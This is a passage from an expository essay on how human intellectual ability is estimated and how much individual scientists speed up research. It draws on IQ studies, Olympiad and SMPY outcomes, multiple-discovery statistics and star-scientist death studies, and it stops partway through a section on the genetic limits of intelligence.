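Biographies start from people who succeeded, so they cannot show how often a gifted child becomes a great scientist, or whether the most gifted children go furthest. To find out, psychologists have to test many children and wait for decades. Catharine Cox, a student of the psychologist Lewis Terman at Stanford University, used a quicker method in *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses* (1926), estimating the childhood IQs of 301 eminent people, most of them long dead, from what biographers had written about them.

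At that time an IQ was still a ratio:

$$\text{IQ}=100\times\frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{actual age}}.$$

A four-year-old who could do the work of a typical eight-year-old scored an IQ of 200. Terman had already given the scientist Francis Galton a score of about 200, largely because of a letter in which Galton, aged four, boasted that he could read any English book. Cox and her fellow raters also estimated mental age from accounts of each person's early reading, schoolwork and letters, then gave one score for childhood and another for early adulthood.

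The scores depended heavily on how many records had survived. John Stuart Mill began Greek at three and later described his education in detail, and the raters gave him 190. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son who left school early to work for a bookbinder, got 105 for his childhood, about the average for all children. When a file contained almost nothing about someone's early years, the raters had no reason to guess far above average. To account for this, Cox added a correction for thin records, which raised the average for the whole group by about 20 points. The correction was also partly a guess, because a childhood with few surviving records could as easily have been ordinary as brilliant.

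The raters sometimes disagreed about what they read. Two of them also scored these people's character traits, and Cox reported that their ratings correlated between 0.13 and 0.83, depending on the trait, with an average of 0.53.

Von Neumann was born too late for Cox's list, but applying her method to him shows how heavily it depends on uncertain biographical details. A rater who treats university calculus as the work of an 18-year-old would put his IQ at 150 if he studied it at twelve, as Macrae's biography says, but at 120 if he was fifteen, which is more likely. A rater who believed the story that he could divide eight-digit numbers at six would put it far higher. The IQs that websites quote for von Neumann, Einstein or Newton are similar guesses, usually based on less work than Cox's. Newton lived two centuries before the first intelligence test, and no test result has been found for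 the other two.

### Terman's children and the two he turned away

Starting in 1921, Terman searched for schoolchildren with very high IQs, mostly in California, and followed the careers of the 1,528 he eventually selected. Many did well in life, but according to Nature (2016), he was disappointed that only a few became esteemed scientists. None won a Nobel Prize. Critics often point out that he had tested two boys who later did, the physicists William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, and rejected both because their scores were too low.

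The story that Terman's study tested and rejected Shockley and Alvarez as boys is probably true, but the details are uncertain. In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists* (2020), Warne, Larsen and Clark accept the story and trace criticism of the rejections to the early 1990s, some seventy years after the tests. Nature gives Shockley's score as 129, while other accounts put both boys in the mid-130s. According to Nautilus, Alvarez was about ten when he took the test.

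The story is weaker evidence against testing than it sounds, because Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,528 would probably contain no winner even if the test worked well. Suppose one child in 5,000 at that level went on to win a science Nobel, a far higher rate than in the general population. The expected number of winners in Terman's group would still be only 0.3, and the chance of having none would be about 74%.

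Tests are also imprecise. If a test has a reliability of 0.9, which is good, its scores typically miss a person's long-run average by

$$15\times\sqrt{1-0.9}\approx 4.7\text{ points}.$$

A boy who scored 135 might therefore reach Terman's cut-off of about 140 on a retest. A score of 129 would be harder to explain by luck, but the Stanford-Binet test that Terman used relied heavily on language and may have underrated two future physicists. Terman also missed other children. Keating (1975) judged from the sample's size and average score that it probably contained too few children with IQs between 140 and 150.

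A child with an IQ of about 130 can grow up to win a Nobel Prize, so a search that selects only children above 140 will miss some future laureates. Children above 140 may still have a better chance of winning than the others.

### Whether extra ability stops mattering

Terman's study seemed to offer another reason to doubt the value of very high scores. According to Nautilus, he found no substantial difference in IQ between the most and least successful men in his group. People often cite results like this to support the *threshold hypothesis*, the idea that ability helps only up to a point, usually put at an IQ of about 120, and that beyond it other qualities decide who achieves most.

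The trouble is that a group like Terman's would give this result even if ability mattered all the way up. Everyone in it had a very high IQ, so the members differed little from one another in the one thing whose effect he wanted to measure. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If IQ and achievement correlate at $r$ in the whole population, and selection shrinks the spread of IQs to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the correlation within the selected group is

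$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

In the top 1% of a bell curve, $u$ is about 0.31, so the spread falls from 15 points to less than 5. A correlation of 0.5 in the population then becomes 0.18 in the group. A researcher with a few hundred people and an imprecise test could easily miss it, because the spread of true differences in the group is about as small as the error in the scores.

A fair test of the threshold hypothesis therefore needs thousands of people, an exam hard enough to separate the very able from each other, and achievements that most of them will not reach. In the early 1970s the psychologist Julian Stanley, whose interest in scientific talent was strongly influenced by Terman's study, began giving 12-year-olds the SAT, the American university entrance exam meant for students about five years older. The best child in a hundred and the best in ten thousand both get nearly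 everything right on an ordinary school test, but their SAT scores are far apart. His project became the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, and its researchers have now followed several groups of these children into middle age.

The project's results go against the threshold hypothesis. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) reports that among people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning as young adolescents, differences in ability still predicted education, careers and creative work decades later. In the project's figures, 13.2% of the top quarter of this group held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter, although everyone in both quarters was far above an IQ of 120.

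Vanderbilt University (2007) reported that 18 participants who later obtained tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at leading American universities had averaged 697 out of 800 on the mathematics SAT at age 13. A score of 700 before age 13 puts a child in about the top 1 in 10,000, so a typical member of this small group had been close to that level and far above the cutoff for the top 1%.

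### The top 1 in 10,000

The most selective part of the project consists of 320 people who took the SAT between 1980 and 1983, before they were 13, and scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal section. In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) combined a survey the participants had answered in their early thirties with information about them at 38 from Google and a publication database.

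By then 44% had a doctorate in research, medicine or law, compared with 23% of people in the top 1% and about 2% of the general population. Tenured professors at research-intensive universities made up 7.5% of the group. Another 15% held at least one patent. (An earlier follow-up by Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, had found them pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. The final figure is about 22 times, probably because some did not finish and because the two papers put the usual rate at different levels.)

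A similar programme at Duke University replicated the findings. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that of 259 people who had reached the same level in childhood, 37% had doctorates by the age of 40, 7.5% had tenure and 9% held a patent. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had joined the study at 11, quotes the results for two older groups with lower cut-offs. Only 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university, although they had had more time to get it.

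The children who did better in mathematics than in verbal reasoning mostly went into science and engineering, and those with the opposite pattern mostly went into writing, the arts and similar fields. Weakness in the other subject doesn't explain these choices, because for 94% of the group even the lower score was in the top 1%.

These differences are large, but more than half of the 320 had no doctorate, and most had no patent. Many were lawyers, doctors, software engineers or managers, and one was a gunnery sergeant in the Marines. A very high score at 12 makes a scientific career much more likely, but the person is still unlikely to become a great scientist.

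A study of this kind also cannot show how much of the advantage comes from ability itself. A child who scores 700 at 12 probably also has educated parents and a good school, and may get into special courses because of the score. Kell and colleagues accept that motivation and opportunity are needed as well as ability.

### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

The SAT tests mathematics that its designers expect ordinary students to know. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, is much closer to what mathematicians do. Each country sends up to six people, who try to solve six new problems worth seven points each.

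Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who took part for the last time between 1981 and 2000 and compared their scores with their later careers. On average they had scored 16 points out of 42. Every extra point went with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations, after allowing for the year and the country. The chances of rarer achievements rose too:

| Achievement | Share of all participants | Increase per extra point |
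|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point |
| Invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points |

Each additional point raises the chance of a doctorate by about 5%, of an invited talk by about 10% and of a Fields Medal by about 15%, in relative terms. Points on the harder problems predicted success better than points on the easier ones. Everyone in this sample was already among the best young problem-solvers in their country, so both results are the opposite of what the threshold hypothesis implies.

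Agarwal and Gaule also compared gold medallists who had completed a doctorate in mathematics with everyone who had earned one at a top-ten department. The gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal. That ratio is imprecise because only about nine of the 4,710 top-ten graduates (0.2%) won the medal. If two or three of them had narrowly missed it, the ratio would be quite different. The Fields Medal also goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which favours people who start early, as Olympiad contestants do.

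Counting more prizes makes the estimates more reliable. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, report that medallists from the science Olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. About 3% of gold medallists from the mathematics contest eventually win one, a rate 60 times that of graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But a 2024 draft by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, which covered 126 awards, put the medallists' share at 5% and the rate for gold medallists at about 1.8%. The estimates seem to depend a good deal on the choice of prizes. In the draft, mathematics contestants won most of the medallists' prizes, and biology contestants won none.

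Both versions agree on the direction, and in both of them silver medallists or weaker candidates do worse than gold medallists.

In the draft, about 1 in 150 silver medallists at the mathematics contest had won a major prize. Most of the best scientists, however, never won an Olympiad medal. In the 2025 figures, people without one won 90% of the top prizes.

Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. (Agarwal and Gaule read the last two figures straight off a logarithmic scale. An exact conversion would change the 34% to about 29%.) Worse universities and the need to earn money could explain these gaps. It is no more plausible that contestants from poorer countries cared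 less about mathematics for its own sake, or trained harder for the contest, so that equal scores concealed unequal ability. A manual search for medallists' current jobs found no sign that those who did not become mathematicians had become researchers in other subjects.

### Where the tests run out

None of these studies reaches the level at which people usually place von Neumann. The top 1 in 10,000 begins about 3.7 SD above average, or an IQ of 156. If abilities follow a bell curve, a group of 320 people chosen at that level will include about one person at +5 SD. Psychologists would need more than 300 such groups to expect one person at +6 SD.

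These studies also could not single out a person of von Neumann's ability. Every test has a *test ceiling*, a highest possible score, and cannot distinguish between people who reach it. In the study by Kell and colleagues, the 21 people who later took advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 on the mathematics SAT before they were 13, so the exam had little room left to separate them. The measures of success have ceilings too, since a doctorate counts the same whether its holder never publishes again or goes on to found game theory.

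An older exam had a much higher ceiling. In the nineteenth century, Cambridge students took a final mathematics exam that lasted 44 hours over eight days, and the university ranked the best of them, called wranglers. Kell and colleagues, summarising marks that Galton collected, report that the top wrangler typically got more than twice the marks of the second and about four times those of the lowest. The examiners said they had designed the marking so that twice the marks meant roughly twice the knowledge. If so, the marks, unlike an IQ score, measured how much a person could do, and they suggest very large differences among people to whom an ordinary test would give similar scores.

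But the exam rewarded speed and years of coaching, and the ranking was a poor guide to who would later achieve the most. The physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Lord Kelvin both came second, and Hardy came fourth.

Someone who still wants a number for von Neumann could try to work backwards from his achievements. Suppose achievement and test scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, and that his achievements stand 6 SD above average. The best guess for his test score is then 0.5 × 6 = 3 SD above average, an IQ of 145. The typical error of that guess is

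$$15\times\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\approx 13\text{ points},$$

so anything from about 120 to 170 would be unsurprising. His colleagues' reports of his speed are a good reason to guess higher, but nobody knows how much higher. An IQ of 190 is possible, and there is no evidence that favours it over 165.

### Tutors

Upbringing may explain some of the differences in achievement that ability tests do not. In a 2022 essay, Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who traced the legends about von Neumann, argued that there are fewer geniuses than there used to be because rich families stopped having private tutors teach their children at home. He argued that a child who spent hours a day talking to an intellectually serious adult learned faster than any classroom allows, and also learned to care about ideas. Mill and von Neumann, who learned at home until he was about ten, both fit this description.

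Scott Alexander replied that many of the greatest scientists had no such education. Newton went to a grammar school, and Faraday and Ramanujan had far less teaching than von Neumann. Alexander added that genius might seem rarer now for simpler reasons, such as earlier scientists having made the easier discoveries.

Examples of tutored children who became great scientists cannot settle whether tutoring made the difference, because nobody has counted the tutored children who achieved little. Thousands of wealthy European families employed tutors, and very few of their children became famous. Von Neumann's two younger brothers grew up in the same household, and neither became a well-known scientist. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because brothers differ in many ways and there were only two of them.

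The direction of cause is also unclear in von Neumann's case. He had governesses first, but university mathematicians began tutoring him after László Rátz, his mathematics teacher at school, noticed how good he was and talked to his father. Their tutoring was a response to his ability, though it presumably increased that ability as well. He wrote his first paper in his teens with one of these tutors, Michael Fekete.

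A recent experiment with very able students avoids this problem. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) studied 620 students from 44 countries, most of them among the top 20 or so contestants in their national competitions. They randomly assigned some to an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and gave the others an equivalent book and a study plan. Students assigned to the course scored 0.16 SD higher on the final exam, although about half of them hardly took part and only 15% participated fully to the end. Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of 0.66 SD for students who participated fully.

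This is a substantial effect for one course, especially because the SD here measures the spread among students who were all already exceptional. It supports Hoel's view that good teaching matters even for the most gifted. But the students with the highest initial ability gained most, so teaching did not replace ability. What the researchers knew about the students beforehand explained only about a tenth of the differences in engagement, so they could not reliably predict who would persist. A daily private tutor might keep students engaged better than an online course, but nobody has tested this for ten years on a random sample of children.

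Agarwal and Gaule describe the case of Maryam Mirzakhani, whom a search for talent based on her early school results would have missed. Her case is a warning against testing only once. She did not stand out in mathematics when she started middle school in Tehran, and preferred literature. Iran was then setting up training camps for gifted students. Within a few years she had won two Olympiad gold medals, the second with a perfect score, and in 2014 she became the first woman to win the Fields Medal.

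### The Hungarian cluster

Von Neumann was also one of a surprising number of scientists who grew up at about the same time in Budapest, which had fewer than a million inhabitants. The others included Wigner, Teller, Szilard, Pólya, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and, a little later, Paul Erdős. Szegő grew up elsewhere in Hungary and came to Budapest for university.

The Hungarian scientists had varied schooling, although many people credit the country's schools for their success. Von Neumann and Wigner attended the Lutheran gymnasium where Rátz taught, Teller and von Kármán went to a different school, Szilard went to a third, and Erdős learned mostly at home from his parents, who were mathematics teachers. Budapest's schools did share a culture of competition. Hungary had a national mathematics contest from 1894, along with a monthly journal of problems for school students. Von Kármán,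 Szegő and Teller all won the contest, and olympiads grew out of contests like it.

Nearly all of these men came from Jewish families, so Alexander leans towards a genetic explanation. The social history would fit just as well. Hungary gave Jews equal civil rights in 1867, and within a generation many Jewish families in Budapest had moved into business and the professions and were spending heavily on education. Both explanations could be true, and the list of names is not enough to distinguish between them.

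Whatever the cause, it need not have been very powerful. If some combination of advantages raised a group's average by 1 SD, the share of its members above the original +4 SD level would be about 43 times as large, because the tail of a bell curve falls off so steeply. A moderate advantage across a whole community can therefore look extraordinary when only its most famous members are counted.

Emigration probably made the cluster more visible. A 1920 law restricted the number of Jewish students at Hungarian universities, and those who got in faced uncertain careers in Hungary. Most of the group went to Germany, where they worked alongside the founders of modern physics, and then fled to Britain or the United States when the Nazis took power. Several worked on the same wartime projects, where American colleagues noticed how many of them there were.

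## How much one scientist changes the pace of research

Test scores help predict who will become a scientist, but they do not measure how much that person speeds up science. A scientist's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that scientist. If others would have made the same discovery a year later, the discoverer brought it forward by a year, however brilliant he was. Minds far more able than von Neumann's would greatly speed up research only if individual ability can have a large counterfactual impact.

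### How uneven output is

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each chemist had in ten years of the index *Chemical Abstracts*, and how many contributions each physicist had in a chronology of physics. According to Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, the number of people with $n$ contributions was about $1/n^2$ of the number with one. Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots=\pi^2/6$, the share of authors with $n$ papers is then

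$$f(n)=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\approx\frac{0.61}{n^2}.$$

61% of authors write one paper, 15% write two, and about 6% write ten or more. If nobody writes more than 300 papers, that 6% write 55% of the total.

Lotka's law is only a rough rule, and Coile complained that later researchers had misapplied it to other fields. It is a *power law*, meaning that the share of authors with $n$ papers falls as a fixed power of $n$. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that power laws are very hard to tell apart from *log-normal* distributions, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, and that the log-normal usually fits better. The two look alike over the range where data exist, but a power law has far more people at the extreme top, so the choice matters when extending the curve to minds more productive than any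 on record.

Either curve could arise without any differences in ability. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, explained Lotka's law by supposing that success makes further success more likely. In a bare version of this process, everyone is equally able. Each new paper comes from an existing author with a probability proportional to the number of papers that author already has, and now and then a newcomer writes one. The group with $n$ papers gains members from the group below and loses them to the group above. For its share to stay steady while the whole population grows, the gains must exceed the losses by just enough:

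$$f(n)=(n-1)f(n-1)-n f(n),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f(n)=\frac{1}{n(n+1)}.$$

Half the authors then have one paper, a sixth have two, and one in 110 has ten. These proportions are fairly close to what Lotka found, and they result entirely from luck and early starts.

Research funding depends partly on earlier success. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above and just below the cut-off. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research money as the losers, although reviewers had judged them almost equal. Ability must also matter, because Olympiad contestants' scores predict their later publications, and they earn those scores before they have careers to build on. But a count of papers can't show how much scientists differ in ability.

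### Eight abilities multiplied together

William Shockley, one of the two future Nobel laureates whom Terman had turned away, proposed that modest differences in ability produce enormous differences in output. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he counted the papers and patents of staff at several American laboratories. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Everyone he counted was good enough to have the job, so the range across all people must be wider.

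Shockley noticed that output was roughly log-normal, and he suggested a reason. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes the journal wants. If the chance of getting through the whole list is the product of eight separate abilities, then

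$$P=F_1\times F_2\times\cdots\times F_8.$$

The logarithm of $P$ is a sum of eight terms, and sums of many independent terms tend to follow a bell curve. A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at every item will produce $1.5^8\approx 26$ times as much. Other cases show how sensitive the product is:

| Compared with a colleague | Output |
|---|---|
| 10% better at all eight | 2.1 times |
| 50% better at all eight | 26 times |
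| Twice as good at all eight | 256 times |
| 50% better at seven, equal at one | 17 times |
| 50% better at seven, a tenth as good at one | 1.7 times |

If this model is right, a mind could outproduce every human researcher by being moderately better at everything, without being exceptional at any one thing. People like that are rare if the abilities vary independently. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that 1 SD in each ability is a factor of 1.25. About one person in 29 would then be 50% better than average at any given ability, but only about one in 7 million would reach a total of 26. People acquire these abilities more or less separately, through heredity and upbringing, whereas someone who designs a mind might be able to improve all of them together. The danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that a single serious weakness cancels nearly the whole advantage.

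The factor of 26 depends on multiplying Shockley's eight items, but some of them look more like stages that take time. If each took a month, someone who was 50% faster at all of them would finish in five and a third months instead of eight, and would write 1.5 times as many papers. In real research, the choice of problem and the quality of the work plausibly multiply, while writing up and revising mostly take time. The log-normal distribution doesn't settle whether the items multiply, because random growth that compounds over a career would also produce it.

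AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, uses Shockley's spread as evidence that the human range is wide, but adds that the spread may reflect learning, non-cognitive skills or several unrelated abilities instead of general ability. That caution seems right, because at least three of the eight items are about determination and judgement under criticism, which no intelligence test measures. Also, a researcher who writes 26 times as many papers advances science 26 times as much only if nobody else would have written them.

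### Discoveries that several people made

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people reached the same result independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that every large population contains plenty of able people, so the timing of an invention depends mainly on whether the earlier inventions it needs already exist.

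The sociologist Robert Merton discussed "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and a colleague had examined 264 of them, of which 179 involved two people, 51 involved three and two involved nine. Merton thought that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been multiples if other scientists hadn't dropped their projects after reading that a rival had finished. He still thought ability mattered, and he described a genius as someone who did alone what would otherwise have taken many scientists. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiples, and the other people involved were about thirty scientists, including several great physicists. Merton's description is more useful than an IQ for describing von Neumann because it measures ability in a definite unit, the number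 of scientists needed to do the same work.

A simple chance model gives an idea of what such lists imply. Suppose that the number of people who independently reach a ripe idea follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unrelated events, with an average of one:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}.$$

If the number of people who discover each ripe idea follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, nobody discovers 37% of ripe ideas, one person discovers 37%, and two or more people discover 26%. The model predicts one third as many triplets as doublets, and Merton's list has 51 triplets and 179 doublets, a ratio of 0.28. The psychologist Dean Simonton made this argument in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979). In the model, if one discoverer had never been born, the chance that somebody else was on the way to the same idea is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63%. A great scientist would then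 be replaceable for most of his results but not all, and nobody could tell beforehand which results depended on him.

Critics of the lists object that the people listed together often did not make the same discovery. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people credited with discovering the conservation of energy in the first half of the nineteenth century, and concluded that they had found different things, which looked alike only to later physicists. Critics also say that multiples are rarer among the deepest results. Calculus and natural selection count against that claim, since two people arrived at each independently, but nobody has counted deep results in a way that would test it.

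Einstein's two theories of relativity provide evidence on both sides of the question of whether one scientist changes the pace of research. Without him, physicists would probably still have had the whole theory of special relativity within a few years. By 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published its equations relating the measurements of observers in relative motion. Henri Poincaré corrected them and announced his results in Paris on 5 June 1905, and Einstein's paper reached its journal on 30 June. The two discoveries differed in that Poincaré still believed in an ether that fills space, while Einstein did without it.

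Few physicists besides Einstein were working towards general relativity. Leopold Infeld, who worked with him in the 1930s, recalled Einstein agreeing that special relativity would have been found without him but doubting that the general theory would have been. Gunnar Nordström had a consistent rival theory by 1913, but it got Mercury's orbit wrong and predicted that gravity would not bend light. In lectures in 1962 and 1963, Richard Feynman reached Einstein's equations by a different route, starting from particle physics and assuming that a massless particle carries gravity much as the photon carries light. He already knew the equations, which made the derivation easier to find. Still, without Einstein, a delay of a few decades seems likelier than the theory never being found, and that would be a very large effect for one person to have.

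An early discovery speeds up research only if other scientists use it. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone used them until three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. Mendel was 34 years ahead of his field and barely changed its pace. Von Neumann's rediscovery of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem made no difference either, because Gödel had already found it.

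### When a star scientist dies

Historical cases depend on guesses about what other people would have done, so economists have studied what happens when a leading scientist dies suddenly. Simply comparing the colleagues of stars with other researchers would not isolate a star's effect, because good scientists choose good partners. A sudden death avoids this problem because it is unrelated to how the colleagues' work was going.

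*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of these stars died suddenly while still active. The economists compared the other faculty members who had written papers with them, about 47 for each star, with similar scientists whose star co-authors had lived. After a death, the collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. If the 47 were about equally productive, this decline equals losing the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the papers the star would have written.

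The losses were larger for collaborators who worked on topics close to the star's. They were no larger for co-authors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency, the National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the collaborators were hurt by losing access to the star's ideas rather than the star's influence.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a later study of whole fields, complicates this picture. It used the deaths of 452 star scientists, including deaths after long illnesses. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, the economists used software to collect the papers on the most similar topics, and treated these as a small field. They compared 3,076 such fields with 31,142 fields whose stars had survived.

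After a star scientist died, papers by their collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, the total hardly changed, and after five years newcomers had made up the whole loss. Their contributions were also unusually good. The number of newcomers' papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of their poorly cited papers did not increase. Most of the growth came from outsiders who addressed the field's central questions with ideas from outside it and did not cite the star. The stars had rarely controlled funding or journals directly, so Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them.

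The newcomers' total output did not rise. They moved into the star's field and wrote less in the ones they had left, so the data do not show that eminent scientists hold research back. The median star was 61 at death, so the study measures the loss of a late career, and a star's best ideas may have spread long before. The economists think the stars' contribution over a lifetime was probably positive, and they warn against applying the result to pure mathematics, where people work in very small groups, or to particle physics, where they share enormous machines.

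Both studies also defined "star" broadly. One life scientist in twenty qualified, and someone at that level is replaceable in a way that Einstein in 1907 was not.

### The German dismissals

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the value of scientists with the value of their laboratories by studying two disasters that hit German universities unevenly. On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that allowed it to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university staff. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and left others standing.

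Losing 10% of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations for decades, while losing the same share of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage, which Waldinger attributes to their role in attracting other good people. A department that lost its best mathematician in 1933 later hired weaker ones.

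An earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009), followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed, however, did not publish noticeably less after losing brilliant colleagues in their department. The two results fit together if a department suffers because it loses its stars and cannot replace them, while the people who remain carry on much as before. They also fit the American finding that stars help people who share the same ideas, wherever they work.

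Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States, so a fall in their old departments' output doesn't mean the world's output fell too. The dismissals are mostly evidence of how much talented scientists matter to the place where they work. Laboratories have also become far more expensive since the 1930s, so losing equipment would presumably harm a modern physics department more than it did then.

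### More researchers for the same progress

If individual scientists drive progress, a world with many more of them should progress much faster. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple identity:

$$\text{growth rate}=\text{research productivity}\times\text{number of researchers}.$$

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen. Research productivity has therefore halved about every 13 years. Making every researcher 26 times as productive, as in Shockley's example, would offset about 60 years of this decline.

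Discoveries may be getting harder to make partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), found that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. A mind that learned much faster than people do would avoid this problem, but not the other likely cause, which is that earlier scientists already made the easier discoveries.

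Other economists dispute this interpretation of the figures. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity has always grown by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. A constant growth rate requires ever larger absolute increases, so researchers' output has fallen less when growth is measured in absolute terms. Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had risen and that patents were still about as closely linked to a firm's growth as before, so they attribute the slowdown to something other than a shortage of ideas.

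Patents are a poor measure of discovery, since lawyers can divide one invention into several. Growth figures for the whole economy are also an imperfect measure of research, because many things besides research affect growth. The figures for chips have much less of this problem, because transistors are easy to count.

### Whether surroundings set the limit

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of the system that solves problems, and that most human intelligence lies outside it, in language, books, tools and other people. He wrote that about seven million people have an IQ above 150, and that most of them are not the people in the news. (If IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the number is closer to three million.) In his view, great scientists had ability that many others shared,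 but they also worked on the right problem at the right time. He concluded that a smarter brain in the same surroundings would accomplish little more, and that an artificial mind could not improve itself explosively. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet it advances at a roughly steady rate while the resources it consumes grow exponentially.

Chollet is right that most people with very high scores do nothing remarkable. But the studies of children in the top 1 in 10,000 contradict the stronger claim that extra ability stops mattering.

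Chollet's argument also concerns adding one able person to a world that other people run. That person has to wait for colleagues to read the work, referees to approve it and instrument makers to build the equipment. All the human evidence is of this kind. The 112 sudden deaths, for instance, removed about 1% of the American elite in life science over 24 years. Such studies estimate what one star adds to a field that already has many, and we have no reason to expect each of a thousand stars who arrive together to add the same amount. They could be one another's colleagues, referees and instrument makers. Much of what he counts as surroundings consists of other minds, so producing many able minds would change the surroundings too.

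Two historical episodes partly test what happens when many able people arrive at once, and their results differ. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied the chemists who fled to the United States from the Nazis. After 1933, American inventors took out 31% more patents in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on the same subjects then published less, and some stopped altogether. The newcomers' papers roughly filled the gap, so the total output of American mathematics did not grow much.

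The most likely explanation for the difference is that chemical firms could hire more inventors when there was more to invent, while the number of university posts in mathematics stayed about the same. Artificial researchers would not need professorships, but they would need computing power and, in most sciences, experiments. Both groups of émigrés were also small compared with the professions they joined, and they thought at the same speed as everyone else.

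## Biological and physical limits on intelligence

All the scientists compared so far had human brains. How close von Neumann came to the limit of intelligence depends on whether one means the limit for humans or for machines. He may have been close to the best that human genes can produce and still far below what a machine could do, or he may have been well short of both.

### Ten thousand small variants

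The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that human genes already allow for people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond the average person. Any two people's DNA differs at a few million places. At some of these places, one version of the DNA makes a person very slightly more intelligent than the other version would. Hsu's argument depends on there being thousands of such places and on their effects adding up.

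Suppose there are $n$ of them, all independent, with two equally common versions at each, and suppose every favourable version adds the same amount. Counting a person's favourable variants is then like counting heads in $n$ coin tosses. The average is $n/2$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}/2$, so someone with all $n$ would stand

$$\frac{n-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}=\sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations above the average. Hsu puts $n$ at roughly 10,000, which gives 100 SD, or an IQ of 1,600.

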